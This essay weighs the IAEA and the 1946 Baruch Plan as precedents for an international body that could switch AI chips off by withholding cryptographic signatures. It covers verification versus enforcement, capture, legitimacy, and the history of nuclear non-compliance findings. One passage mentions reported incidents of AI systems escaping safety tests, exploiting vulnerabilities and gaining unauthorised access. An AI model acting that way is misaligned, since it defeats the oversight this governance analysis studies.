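# Verification without enforcement: why the IAEA may be a poor precedent for an AI kill switch

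## A body that reports and a body that can switch chips off

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories into weapons. An inspector who finds a violation writes a report, which goes to a board of governments. If the board agrees that something is wrong, it refers the matter to the United Nations Security Council. The governments on the Council then decide how to respond, and sometimes they take no action.

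Since 2023, company heads, politicians and researchers have proposed an "IAEA for AI". A few designs for controlling advanced AI would instead create an institution whose cryptographic signature AI chips need to keep running. If such a key-holder finds a violation, it can stop the chips by declining to sign, without needing another body's agreement.

Verification means checking whether a party keeps to agreed rules, while enforcement means stopping or penalizing violations. The IAEA does a great deal of verification and very little enforcement. It can detect and report a violation but relies on others to act. People who cite it as a precedent for controlling AI are mostly thinking of its verification record, and it is an open question how much of that record applies to a body that can switch chips off.

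### The nuclear arrangement

In December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in a speech to the United Nations. After several years of negotiation, the agency's founding treaty, the Statute, entered into force on 29 July 1957. According to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), the agency's job from the start was both to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology and to apply safeguards, the accounting, inspections and monitoring meant to show that nuclear material does not end up in weapons.

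The second job is now a large operation. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the work in 2025 involved nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 checked seals. The agency had only 180 members in September 2025 (IAEA, 2025), but a state can have a safeguards agreement without joining.

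Most states accept safeguards because of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. VCDNP (2022), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, explains that the treaty bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and requires these states to accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear energy programmes. The ban does not cover the five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China.

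Governments, not inspectors, run the agency. Thirty-five of them sit on its Board of Governors, which generally meets five times a year, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors* page. The outgoing Board designates some of the next members, and the General Conference of all member states elects the rest. The Board decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement. Findings of non-compliance are rare. VCDNP counted six cases up to 2022. After a finding, the IAEA Statute requires the Board to report the non-compliance to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

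The Security Council is the UN organ that can order sanctions binding on every member state or authorise the use of force. Five of its fifteen members are permanent, the same five that the NPT lets keep nuclear weapons, and each can veto a substantive decision by voting against it. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, illustrates the veto's effect with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which does for chemical weapons roughly what the IAEA does for nuclear ones. In 2021 that organisation suspended Syria's privileges for violating the chemical weapons treaty. Stricter measures then failed in the Security Council, where Syria had Russia's support.

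### Chips and signatures

Training and running a large AI model takes a very large number of simple calculations, and an AI chip is a processor that performs many of them at once. The developer of a leading model needs many thousands of these chips, in data centres that use a lot of electricity and cooling. The model itself is a file that anyone who has it can copy, but the chips are physical objects. A factory makes a definite number of them, each can carry a serial number, and somebody has to ship, house and power them.

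The chips also come from only a few firms. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary otherwise opposed to the nuclear comparison, grants that Nvidia dominates the design of these chips and that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates production of the most advanced ones, using machines from a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML. This is why plans for controlling large-scale AI so often come to rely on counting chips.

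A cryptographic signature is a short piece of data that proves who approved a message. The signer computes it from the message and a secret number, called the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature belongs to exactly that message, and forging a signature without the private key is infeasible. A chip could store the public key, regularly check for a newly signed permission, and shut down if none arrives. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, has suggested a version in which each permission would last a week.

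Under this arrangement, the chips stop and stay stopped when too few key-holders agree to sign, whereas the accused state carries on as before when the Security Council cannot agree. A weekly signature also requires fifty-two decisions a year, even if most of them are a formality, while the Board of Governors meets about five times a year.

### Four steps inside "control"

The word "control" covers four separate steps that different people can take: detecting a possible violation, judging whether it is one, deciding how to respond, and carrying out the response.

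Nuclear practice already separates detecting non-compliance from judging it. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* describes the Statute's procedure as a sequence in which inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board, which makes a formal finding. The Statute leaves the governments on the Board free to disagree with the agency's staff.

AI kill switches are mechanisms that rapidly halt an AI system during a harmful incident. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) calls whoever has technical control of such a mechanism the "intervention owner" and points out that this need not be the company that developed the technology. Some of the proposals it reviews would let government officials order a shutdown, but the intervention owner would still have to carry out the order and could delay.

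Feldgoise and colleagues also say that anyone issuing such an order has to know where the incident comes from, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to verify the result. A signing key doesn't provide any of this information, so its holder still needs inspectors, either its own or someone else's.

| Step | IAEA | Key-holder |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Yes, through inspectors, cameras, seals and samples | Only if it has inspectors of its own; otherwise it depends on outside information |
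| Judging | Yes, through a non-compliance finding by the Board | Yes, whenever it signs or declines to sign |
| Deciding on a response | Only within narrow limits, such as cutting off the agency's own assistance; sanctions and force are for the Security Council and individual states | Yes |
| Carrying it out | No, apart from withdrawing that assistance | Yes: without a signature, the chips stop |

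The IAEA has decades of experience with the top row, where a key-holder might start with none. It has little experience with the bottom two rows. A designer could put the inspectors and the key in one organisation, but it would then perform all four steps, which no international nuclear body has done.

### The "IAEA for AI" since 2023

The slogan took hold in the spring of 2023. According to the reference list in an article from CIRSD (2023), a Belgrade think tank, *The Economist* published a call by two AI experts for an international AI agency on 18 April. A month later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* said the company expected that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. This authority would inspect systems, require audits and test for compliance with safety standards. It would also restrict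 how widely developers could deploy a system, which is more than the IAEA can do to a state's nuclear programme.

Others took up the idea within weeks. CIRSD names the AI ethics specialists Rumman Chowdhury and Gary Marcus and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among the idea's advocates. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed such an agency, and British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pitched it to US President Joe Biden, hoping to house it in Britain. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, thought it "likely a pipe dream" to set one up fast enough to keep pace with AI.

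People who cite the IAEA as a model for AI have different aims. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an agency that would harmonise and monitor national rules, with computing power as the quantity to measure. Paul Scharre of CNAS, in an interview with CyberScoop, described a trade in which states would accept controls on where chips go and licences for the data centres that train models, in return for easier access to very capable models for peaceful use. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the inspectors' methods mechanism by mechanism. Apart from OpenAI's deployment limits, these are mostly plans for verification.

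The most recent proposals also call only for the work of a reporting body. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers of 21 countries, with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). At a high-level Security Council meeting on AI the next day, Altman called for common standards and rapid incident reporting, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed evaluation and verification systems (Xinhua, 2026, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*).

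The usual objections concern the technology. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, argue that a nuclear bomb requires special materials, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and that inspectors can detect the tiniest traces of them. AI, they argue, is essentially software that serves almost any purpose, and open-source release spreads it further. AI Frontiers makes a similar case and adds that smugglers have moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale despite export controls, that better algorithms get more out of each chip, and that Chinese firms may in time match the present suppliers. It also argues that a single crude bomb transforms a state's strategic position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually. Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) reports that Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher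 at the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, considers an AI counterpart of the IAEA unlikely because of concerns about AI's spread.

These objections are strongest against any attempt to police models themselves, since no inspector will find a copied file on a laptop. They are weaker against a scheme that covers only chips in bulk. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, thinks computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because there is one TSMC and one ASML but there are nine nuclear powers, maybe soon ten. Smuggling makes the count of chips inaccurate, but it is less clear that anyone could hide a cluster large enough to train a leading model.

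Another objection from 2023 is weaker now. Afina and Lewis saw no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* held that nobody had yet established credible paths to one. By September 2026 the 21 governments were referring to AI systems that had escaped safety tests, exploited security vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Though these incidents fall well short of a catastrophe, they mean that concern about the risk no longer rests on conjecture alone.

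### The objection from powers

Another objection concerns what the institution is allowed to do, and it would stand even if chips were as easy to trace as uranium. Part of this objection, as Wasil states it, is that the IAEA inspects, evaluates and reports but does not punish, so enforcement depends on what the great powers happen to want. Brundage drew a similar lesson in June 2025, when Iran was being bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the agency's main conclusions about the country. Marginal Revolution's *How effective was the IAEA?* (2023), an early reply to OpenAI on an economics blog, quotes an official work that describes the agency as "essentially irrelevant to the nuclear arms race" for nearly forty years. In each case, the worry is that a copy of the IAEA would be too weak.

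If the new body is strong because it holds the key, the IAEA's history is a poor guide for a different reason. Governments admitted the agency's inspectors, paid for them and mostly believed them, knowing that the agency could do little to them on its own. Nobody has seen how the same governments would treat an inspectorate that could halt part of their economy by doing nothing for a week. This difference bears on capture, legitimacy and willingness to join.

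Capture occurs when a state, company or faction gains enough influence over an institution to turn its decisions to its own ends. If a state captured the IAEA's Board of Governors, it would get a slanted report, which other governments could read and disbelieve. Capturing a key-holder for an AI kill switch would give the state a say in whether its rivals' chips run, and other governments could not restart those chips by disputing the decision. This leaves open who would attempt capture and whether the switch itself would attract them.

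Legitimacy can mean an institution's right to rule, or the belief among those subject to it that it has that right. Even the IAEA's modest powers provoked a dispute over legitimacy. According to Mayhew, India's delegate warned in the 1956 negotiations that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before it. A 1999 amendment on the Board's composition has still not entered into force. Wide membership is not an obvious cure either. *Who watches the watchers*, an essay on the history of arms control, finds that agreements with many parties gained room for consultation but lost power to inspect. So it is unclear what would give any body the right to switch off a country's data centres, or what would persuade the country that the body had that right.

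Countries have a reason to join the IAEA. A speaker in the CyberScoop article describes them going to Vienna for help with everything from radiotherapy to nuclear power plants. A key-holder would have to offer at least as much, since it would ask much more of them. Chatham House (2026), a London policy institute, already considers international coordination on AI close to impossible under the technology's present political economy. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the September 2026 statement, which asked them only to consider a body that checks and convenes.

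## The Baruch Plan of 1946: an atomic authority with direct power, which was refused

Eleven years before the IAEA opened, the United States proposed an agency that would have controlled the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making material for a bomb. This agency is the nearest nuclear precedent for a key-holder, because states would have depended on it for something they could not lawfully get anywhere else. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between nuclear and AI governance, finds that researchers mostly treat the failure as a warning. It is hard to say, though, whether the Soviet Union rejected the plan because of the agency's power.

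### An authority that would own the plants

In December 1945, four months after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to propose a UN commission on atomic energy. The General Assembly created the commission the following month, and the State Department needed a plan to present to it. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, recruited five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, chaired the group. Their plan became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

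Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, began, like nearly everyone else, with the idea of a treaty banning atomic weapons and inspectors to check compliance. Within two months they had unanimously rejected it. Material for a power station and material for a bomb go through most of the same steps, so an inspector would have to judge what the owner intended. One uranium enrichment plant would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments, and able scientists would not want the job. Inspectors also could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

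The consultants proposed instead to take the dangerous work away from states altogether. An Atomic Development Authority would mine all uranium and thorium, run the refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and do all the research on atomic explosives. States and companies could do the rest, such as running research reactors and some power stations, under licence and with fuel leased from the Authority. Inspection would be much simpler because anyone else's uranium mine would be illegal, whatever its owner meant to do with the ore. The consultants thought it far easier to spot "an operation that should not be going on at all" than a lawful one that somebody was misusing.

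The fuel lease is the part of the plan most like a signing key. The Authority would have kept ownership of the fuel, and licensed power reactors would have needed more from time to time as they used it up. The Authority could presumably have shut down a country's reactors slowly by not refueling them.

The Authority's own plants were a weaker point, since each would stand on some country's soil. Barnard and colleagues did not think the Authority could defend them, and expected any UN guard to be "little more than a token". They proposed instead to spread plants and stockpiles among countries in a strategic balance. If a state seized those on its territory, other states would take the seizure as a warning and would have similar plants within their own borders to fall back on. An AI key-holder would be in a stronger position, at least in principle, because a seized chip would stop working when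 its last permission ran out, provided nobody could break the lock, whereas a seized enrichment plant would keep working for whoever held it.

The consultants also relied on the Authority to "denature" leased fuel so that nobody could readily use it in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that this is not technically possible, though people at the time believed it was.

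### What Baruch added

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch addressed the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, and Atomic Archive reproduces the full speech as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He kept the Authority, although Zaidi and Dafoe find that he left more of the mining and refining to private industry. His main addition was punishment for countries that violated the agreement.

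The consultants had left the response to a seizure to other nations, acting alone or together. Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for five violations:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
- possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb illegally;
- seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed;
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
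- running a dangerous project without a licence from the Authority, or in breach of one.

Under the plan, penalties for violations were to be as immediate and certain as possible, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Baruch argued that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and that this left too little time for debate.

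Baruch did not say who would carry out the punishment. In the version the Commission adopted in December, the Authority would report serious violations to the treaty's members, the General Assembly and the Security Council, and a grave violation might give states a right to act in self-defence. Even this Authority, which could withhold fuel, would therefore have left the hardest cases to governments, and punishing a great power would have meant war or the threat of it.

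Some American officials doubted it was wise to discuss punishment at all. Later in June, James E. Doyle advised Acheson to limit the talks to what an international authority would do, and said it was unwise "to branch out to the enforcement problem now" (*Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle*, 1946).

The order of steps mattered as much as the penalties. Taken together, the consultants' report and Baruch's speech give roughly this sequence:

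1. The United States discloses enough for the Commission to understand the proposals.
2. States ratify a charter, the Authority comes into being, and the United States gives it more scientific information.
3. The Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and takes control of them.
4. It takes over the American plants and builds similar ones in other countries.
5. The United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has, and hands over the remaining know-how.

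Baruch promised the last step only once the control system was working and the punishments were in place, and he gave no date. Acheson's committee had stressed that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs when the agency opened. The consultants added that the United States would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down halfway, because plants capable of making bombs would still be on its soil.

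### The Soviet reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a draft treaty that put disarmament first. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty coming into force, when only the United States had any. Two committees under the Security Council would organise the exchange of scientific information and see that states kept the treaty. Each state would punish violators under its own law. In late July, according to the press report *Atomic Energy* on Papers Past, Gromyko insisted that the Security Council could also impose sanctions under his plan, though the Soviet Union would have kept its veto there.

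The Soviets objected mainly to the plan's sequence. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, told the General Assembly in October that the Baruch Plan was a device for preserving the American monopoly. Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, had made much the same point. He wrote that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The survey in step 3 would make the Soviets show both while the United States kept its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could collect the information and then abandon the plan with little loss to itself. Baruch dismissed Wallace's account as "misinformation or complete distortion".

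The Soviet Union also expected to lose every vote. Nuremberg.Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), a Russian account, stresses that the plan provided for majority decisions and that the United States had the majority. The account takes the Soviet side, but this point is hard to dispute, since only Poland among the Commission's twelve members ever looked likely to side with Moscow.

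Moscow also did not want an outside body to interfere in the Soviet economy. Foreign geologists would have had a standing right to survey Soviet territory, and an international staff would have run Soviet uranium mines. The consultants expected about half of any large atomic power industry to be an international monopoly. The Soviet government, which planned its whole economy, would therefore have depended for some of its electricity on a body in which its rivals could outvote it.

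### Ten votes to none

The Soviet position shifted during the autumn. The historian David Holloway traces the change in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, using cables from Stalin's personal archive. In October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, complained to Molotov that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November Molotov proposed adding permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, to the Soviet demands. Stalin agreed two days later.

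By the end of the year the dispute had narrowed, at least in public. Kihss (1946), in a newspaper report of the final session, called the veto over punishments "the only major item of divergence". Gromyko accepted that inspectors could take routine decisions by majority vote. But he refused to let the Security Council order sanctions for a violation without the agreement of all five great powers, saying this would contradict the UN Charter.

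On 30 December 1946, ten members of the Commission approved the report containing Baruch's principles, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The approval did not help Baruch, because the report went next to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the veto he wanted to remove. In March 1947 the Council asked for a second report. Debate continued into 1948, but OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, describes the plan as dead by early 1947.

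Both countries had continued their bomb programs throughout. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August. In November 1951, Western governments were still offering the majority plan as a basis for control, and the Soviet Union again called for a ban.

### What sank it

The veto seems the obvious reason the plan failed, because the delegates were arguing about it at the end. *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, a reference essay in American Foreign Relations, blames Baruch. The three foreign ministers had agreed in Moscow on a commission answerable to the Security Council, where the veto would protect each great power, and Baruch "immediately derailed" the talks by attacking that protection. Wallace also blamed the impasse on Baruch's inflexibility.

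But it isn't clear what the clause against the veto would have changed. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on the historian Gregg Herken, think the veto question probably had no strategic value, since the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, and no voting rule could supply or remove that threat. The Soviet Union still had a reason to defend the veto, because it expected to be in the minority at the UN for years. That was a reason to reject the clause, but not necessarily the rest of the plan.

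On the day of the vote, the Dutch delegate suggested a separate vote on the veto clauses but then dropped the idea. That vote might have shown whether the Soviet Union could accept the rest of the plan. Apparently it could not. In the same session Gromyko again asked for item-by-item corrections and an early treaty banning the bomb, so the dispute over sequence was still unresolved.

Holloway's evidence gives further reason to doubt that the veto explains the Soviet refusal. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Holloway reads the cables as showing careful attention to the negotiations, but not a belief that agreement was possible or even desirable. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. This is a late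 recollection of another man's intentions, but it is consistent with when the Soviet programme began.

The Americans were hardly more willing. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused any agreement that would eliminate American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not develop its own. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 his administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. They also cite the historian Shane Maddock, who takes the harsher view that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda from the start.

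Other historians look to the wider conflict between the two governments, which were already at odds over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran. That conflict is difficult to separate from the American monopoly, because the bomb itself shaped how each side treated the other, according to an argument by Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko that Skorobogatov recounts in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*. Craig and Radchenko date the first signs of the split to 1943, when Roosevelt and Churchill decided to keep the project secret.

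Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were needed to produce it. They doubt that better policymaking would have helped. Success would have required something like military parity between the two powers or, as the historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated, Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945. They also admit that historians have studied the Soviet side much less than the American one.

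If that is right, as it probably is, the refusal in 1946 is weak evidence that states will reject direct power itself, because two governments that both meant to have the bomb would have refused a weaker authority as well. Designers of AI controls can learn more from the quarrel over sequence. A country that leads in chips would be repeating Baruch's order of steps if it asked its rivals to open their data centres while it kept its own lead until the last stage. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites a similar warning from Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that rivals cannot be expected to see a plan as fair if it locks in one nation's advantage. The consultants of 1946 had themselves written that the timing of the steps "may be decisive for the acceptability of the international controls", and they left it to the negotiators.

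### The weaker agency that states accepted

By the time Eisenhower proposed a new agency in December 1953, Stalin was dead and the Soviet Union had been a nuclear power for four years. Moscow was sceptical at first, but by January 1954 the two governments were quietly exchanging views on storing and sharing nuclear material for peaceful use, according to the Toynbee Prize Foundation (2024). The talks later widened to other countries. *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* lists the Soviet motives as political influence, scientific collaboration and a wish to stop the United States from dominating peaceful atomic energy worldwide.

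The agency that states agreed on in 1956 lacked almost everything that would have made Baruch's Authority powerful. States kept their mines, enrichment plants and reactors, and the nuclear powers kept their bombs, with no timetable for giving them up. Punishment remained with the Security Council, where permanent members could veto it. The new agency could supply nuclear material and help with projects, but it had no monopoly, so a country it refused could turn to other suppliers. That left it with promotion and inspection. Ten years earlier, Acheson's consultants had judged that inspection was hopeless as the main safeguard as long as states ran the dangerous plants themselves.

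Some of the agency's weakness was surely necessary for agreement, since neither superpower was going to hand over its plants. But the American monopoly had also ended by then, which removed the argument over who should disarm first, so the two negotiations differ in more than the strength of the agency.

Even the modest powers that survived met resistance, much of it from countries with no bomb and little nuclear industry. VCDNP's *Inspectors for Peace* (2023) reports that Elisabeth Roehrlich, a historian of the agency, finds more conflict in the negotiations between the global North and South than between East and West. Developing countries feared that safeguards would divide the world into atomic "haves" and "have-nots". The Soviet Union, which had added inspection to its own demands in 1946, backed India and others in opposing the safeguards.

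The negotiators left it unclear how safeguards would work in practice. The agency hired its first inspector two years after it opened. It carried out its first safeguards inspection only in 1962, according to *Inspectors for Peace*, the Arms Control Association's review of Roehrlich's history.

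## What the IAEA can do when a state breaks the rules

The IAEA made its first formal finding against a state in 1991, thirty-four years after it opened. Article XII.C of its Statute sets out the procedure, a chain of reports ending at the Security Council, and lists a few sanctions that the agency can impose itself. The Board of Governors has used one of these sanctions, but they hurt only a state that needs something from the agency or its members.

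### From the inspector to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute makes almost every step between the inspector and the Security Council compulsory. The director general "shall thereupon transmit" the inspectors' findings to the Board. The Board must tell the state to correct any violation "which it finds to have occurred" and report the violation to the agency's members and the UN. Only the sanctions are optional, and they come later, if the state has not corrected the violation within a reasonable time.

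In *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, Findlay (2015) reviewed every case up to that year and found that none had run as simply as the almost automatic process the Statute suggests, because people make choices at each stage.

Inspectors now report to a deputy director general for safeguards, a post the Statute does not mention. This official sends the director general a monthly list of discrepancies, most minor, and decides which ones look like a credible case. The staff usually try to settle a problem with the plant's operator or the national nuclear authority. If that fails, the director general can call in the ambassador, write to a minister or fly to the capital, all before telling the Board. This lets a state correct an honest mistake without embarrassment, but it also gives a dishonest state time to remove evidence. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards,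 made that complaint to Findlay about the practice of Mohamed ElBaradei, who became director general in 1997.

The Board's finding is itself a political decision by 35 governments. None has a veto, and a simple majority of those voting is enough. Iraq was on the Board in July 1991 when the Board found against it, and it cast the only opposing vote. Governors prefer to decide by consensus, but consensus has become harder to reach. Thirty-one governors voted for the finding against Iraq, 28 for the one against North Korea in 1993, and 17 for the one against Syria in 2011. Six opposed the Syria finding and 11 abstained, so it passed with the support of fewer than half the Board.

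Lawyers disagree about whether the Board must report a state once it has found a violation. The safeguards agreements that NPT members without nuclear weapons sign are worded more loosely than the Statute. If the agency is "not able to verify" that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons, the Board "may" make the reports described in Article XII.C of the Statute. In November 2003 the agency's lawyers concluded that reporting is therefore at the Board's discretion. According to Findlay, they did not share this opinion with the Board. Carlson (2022) argues in *IAEA safeguards* that the negotiators wrote "may" so that the Board could report a state on strong suspicion, without proof, and not so that it could withhold a finding.

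Both readings are based on the same negotiating records, but the Board's practice has been closer to the lawyers' reading. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 but did not report this to the Security Council until February 2006. It has also created a milder kind of report, "for information purposes", that appears in no legal document.

### A violation without a definition

Governments have never agreed on what non-compliance is. The agency's glossary, which has no legal force, defines it as a "violation by a State of a safeguards agreement" but doesn't say what counts as a violation. Findlay thinks the vagueness is deliberate. Governments that help write a precise definition know that others may one day apply it to them.

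Carlson defines non-compliance as a breach serious enough to defeat the purpose of the agreement. Diverting material to a weapon qualifies, and so does refusing to cooperate, even if nobody can show what the state is hiding. When a state has only failed to declare something, Carlson would presume that it may be concealing weapons work and leave it to the state to show otherwise.

In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Pierre Goldschmidt, another former head of safeguards, proposes instead that the Board by default treat any special report on a particular state as a report of non-compliance, unless the report explicitly says otherwise. Australia suggested in 2004 that only breaches with implications for international peace and security should count as non-compliance. But the Security Council has no settled definition of a threat to peace and security either, and Findlay points out that the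 quantity of undeclared material is a poor guide, since the small amount in North Korea came from a weapons programme and the small amounts in South Korea did not. He would rather keep the flexibility and let precedents build up case by case, as in common law.

It is reasonable for a body that only reports to leave "violation" undefined, because a disputed finding leads only to another meeting. A finding by whoever holds the keys to an AI kill switch would shut down chips, so governments would presumably want to know beforehand what counts as a violation. They have not agreed on this even for nuclear material, where the forbidden object, a bomb, is easier to define.

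As IAEA director general, Hans Blix used the word "non-compliance" in his reports on Iraq, Romania and North Korea. His successor, Mohamed ElBaradei, wrote "breach" instead when the Iranian case arose in 2003, because the United States wanted "non-compliance" to trigger referral to the Security Council. Yukiya Amano, who succeeded ElBaradei, also avoided "non-compliance", at least in his reports on Iran and Syria.

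### The sanctions in the Statute

If a state does not correct a violation, the IAEA Statute lets the Board order the agency and member states to reduce or suspend their assistance to that state. In June 1994, the Board suspended the agency's technical help to North Korea, except for medical projects. North Korea left the agency three days later.

The Board can also call for the return of materials and equipment that the agency or its members have supplied. It cannot collect them itself, so the state would have to cooperate or others would have to pressure it. Findlay mentions no such call in the North Korean case, where one might most expect it, and says the Board has generally preferred to report a state to the Security Council.

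Under Article XIX, the General Conference can suspend a member that has "persistently violated" the Statute or an agreement from the rights and privileges of membership, but only on the Board's recommendation and by a two-thirds majority. The Board cited this article as a warning to Iraq in 1991. Findlay's case histories include no suspension for a violation. By contrast, a member that falls two years behind with its contributions automatically loses its vote under the same article, unless the General Conference makes an exception.

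The agency's strongest powers are in Article XII.A, and some resemble parts of the 1946 plan. The agency may examine the design of a reactor and withhold approval if the reactor would further a military purpose. It may approve or reject the method a state uses to process spent fuel. It may require a state to deposit surplus plutonium with the agency to prevent stockpiling. Its inspectors are to have access "at all times to all places and data" that they need.

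These rights apply to the agency's own projects and to arrangements in which the parties ask for safeguards, and only as far as they are relevant. The founders expected the agency to work mainly through projects, storing and distributing nuclear material that members handed over. Most safeguards now come from NPT agreements, whose exclusive purpose is verification. According to Carlson, the rights in Article XII.A take effect only through a specific agreement, while those in Article XII.C do not need one. Inspectors therefore use the rights to records and access every day, within the limits of each agreement. The power to demand surplus plutonium seems never to have been used, and it played no part in the cases the Board has judged.

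The Board is reluctant to use its sanctions for two reasons. A member can leave the agency by written notice and may also leave the NPT, ending the inspectors' access. And a state that can do without outside help loses little if sanctioned, as an early case in Pakistan showed. Canada had supplied fuel under safeguards for a power reactor in Karachi, but by 1981 Pakistan was making its own. The reactor kept running, and the director general told the Board that he could no longer verify that nobody was diverting its fuel. Pakistan later accepted extra safeguards, after his report put it under political pressure.

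Withholding a signature that AI chips need in order to run is the same type of sanction, since it works only if a country depends on what is withheld. It would be much stronger than the IAEA's if all the chips in a country's data centres needed the signature, but about as weak if the country had enough computing power that didn't need it.

### Six states reported

The Board has found six states in non-compliance and reported all of them to the Security Council. Most of the dates in the table come from Findlay. The dates in the third column run up to the Board's decision to report.

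| State | How the violation came to light | Time from discovery to report | What the Security Council did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Council ordered inspections, relying on intelligence | About two months from the first inspection, to July 1991 | Had already ordered disarmament in April 1991 | Inspectors dismantled the programme; the last weapons-related sanctions ended in December 2010 |
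| Romania | A new government disclosed that the old one had secretly separated plutonium in 1985 | About two months, to June 1992 | Received the report for information | Romania had already corrected the breach |
| North Korea | Samples from the first inspections contradicted its declaration | About ten months, to April 1993 | Called on it to comply in 1993; imposed sanctions in October 2006 | Left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
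| Libya | It announced that it was giving up its weapons programmes, after secret talks with Britain and the United States | About three months, to March 2004 | Received the report for information and welcomed Libya's cooperation | Gave up the programme; routine safeguards from 2008 |
| Iran | An opposition group named secret sites in August 2002 | Three and a half years, to February 2006 | Imposed sanctions from December 2006 | A negotiated settlement in 2015, and new disputes after it |
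| Syria | Israel bombed a suspected reactor in September 2007, and the United States gave the agency evidence in April 2008 | Just over three years from the US evidence, to June 2011 | Had taken no action by October 2015 | The agency still had no further access to the site in 2015 |

The agency's own inspections exposed only one of the five serious cases, North Korea. Iraq's violations came to light through a war, Libya's through a confession, Iran's through an opposition group and Syria's through an air raid. How long it took to report a state to the UN Security Council had little to do with how serious the violation was. Romania and Libya, which admitted what had happened, and Iraq, which had just lost a war, were reported sooner than Iran and Syria, which disputed the evidence and had allies on the Board. Those two cases each took more than three years.

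Syria is the clearest example of an IAEA finding that had no consequences. By May 2011 the agency had concluded that the bombed building was "very likely a nuclear reactor", although Syria had razed the site and put up a new building. Russia argued that a reactor that no longer existed could not threaten international peace, and the Security Council was soon preoccupied with Syria's civil war.

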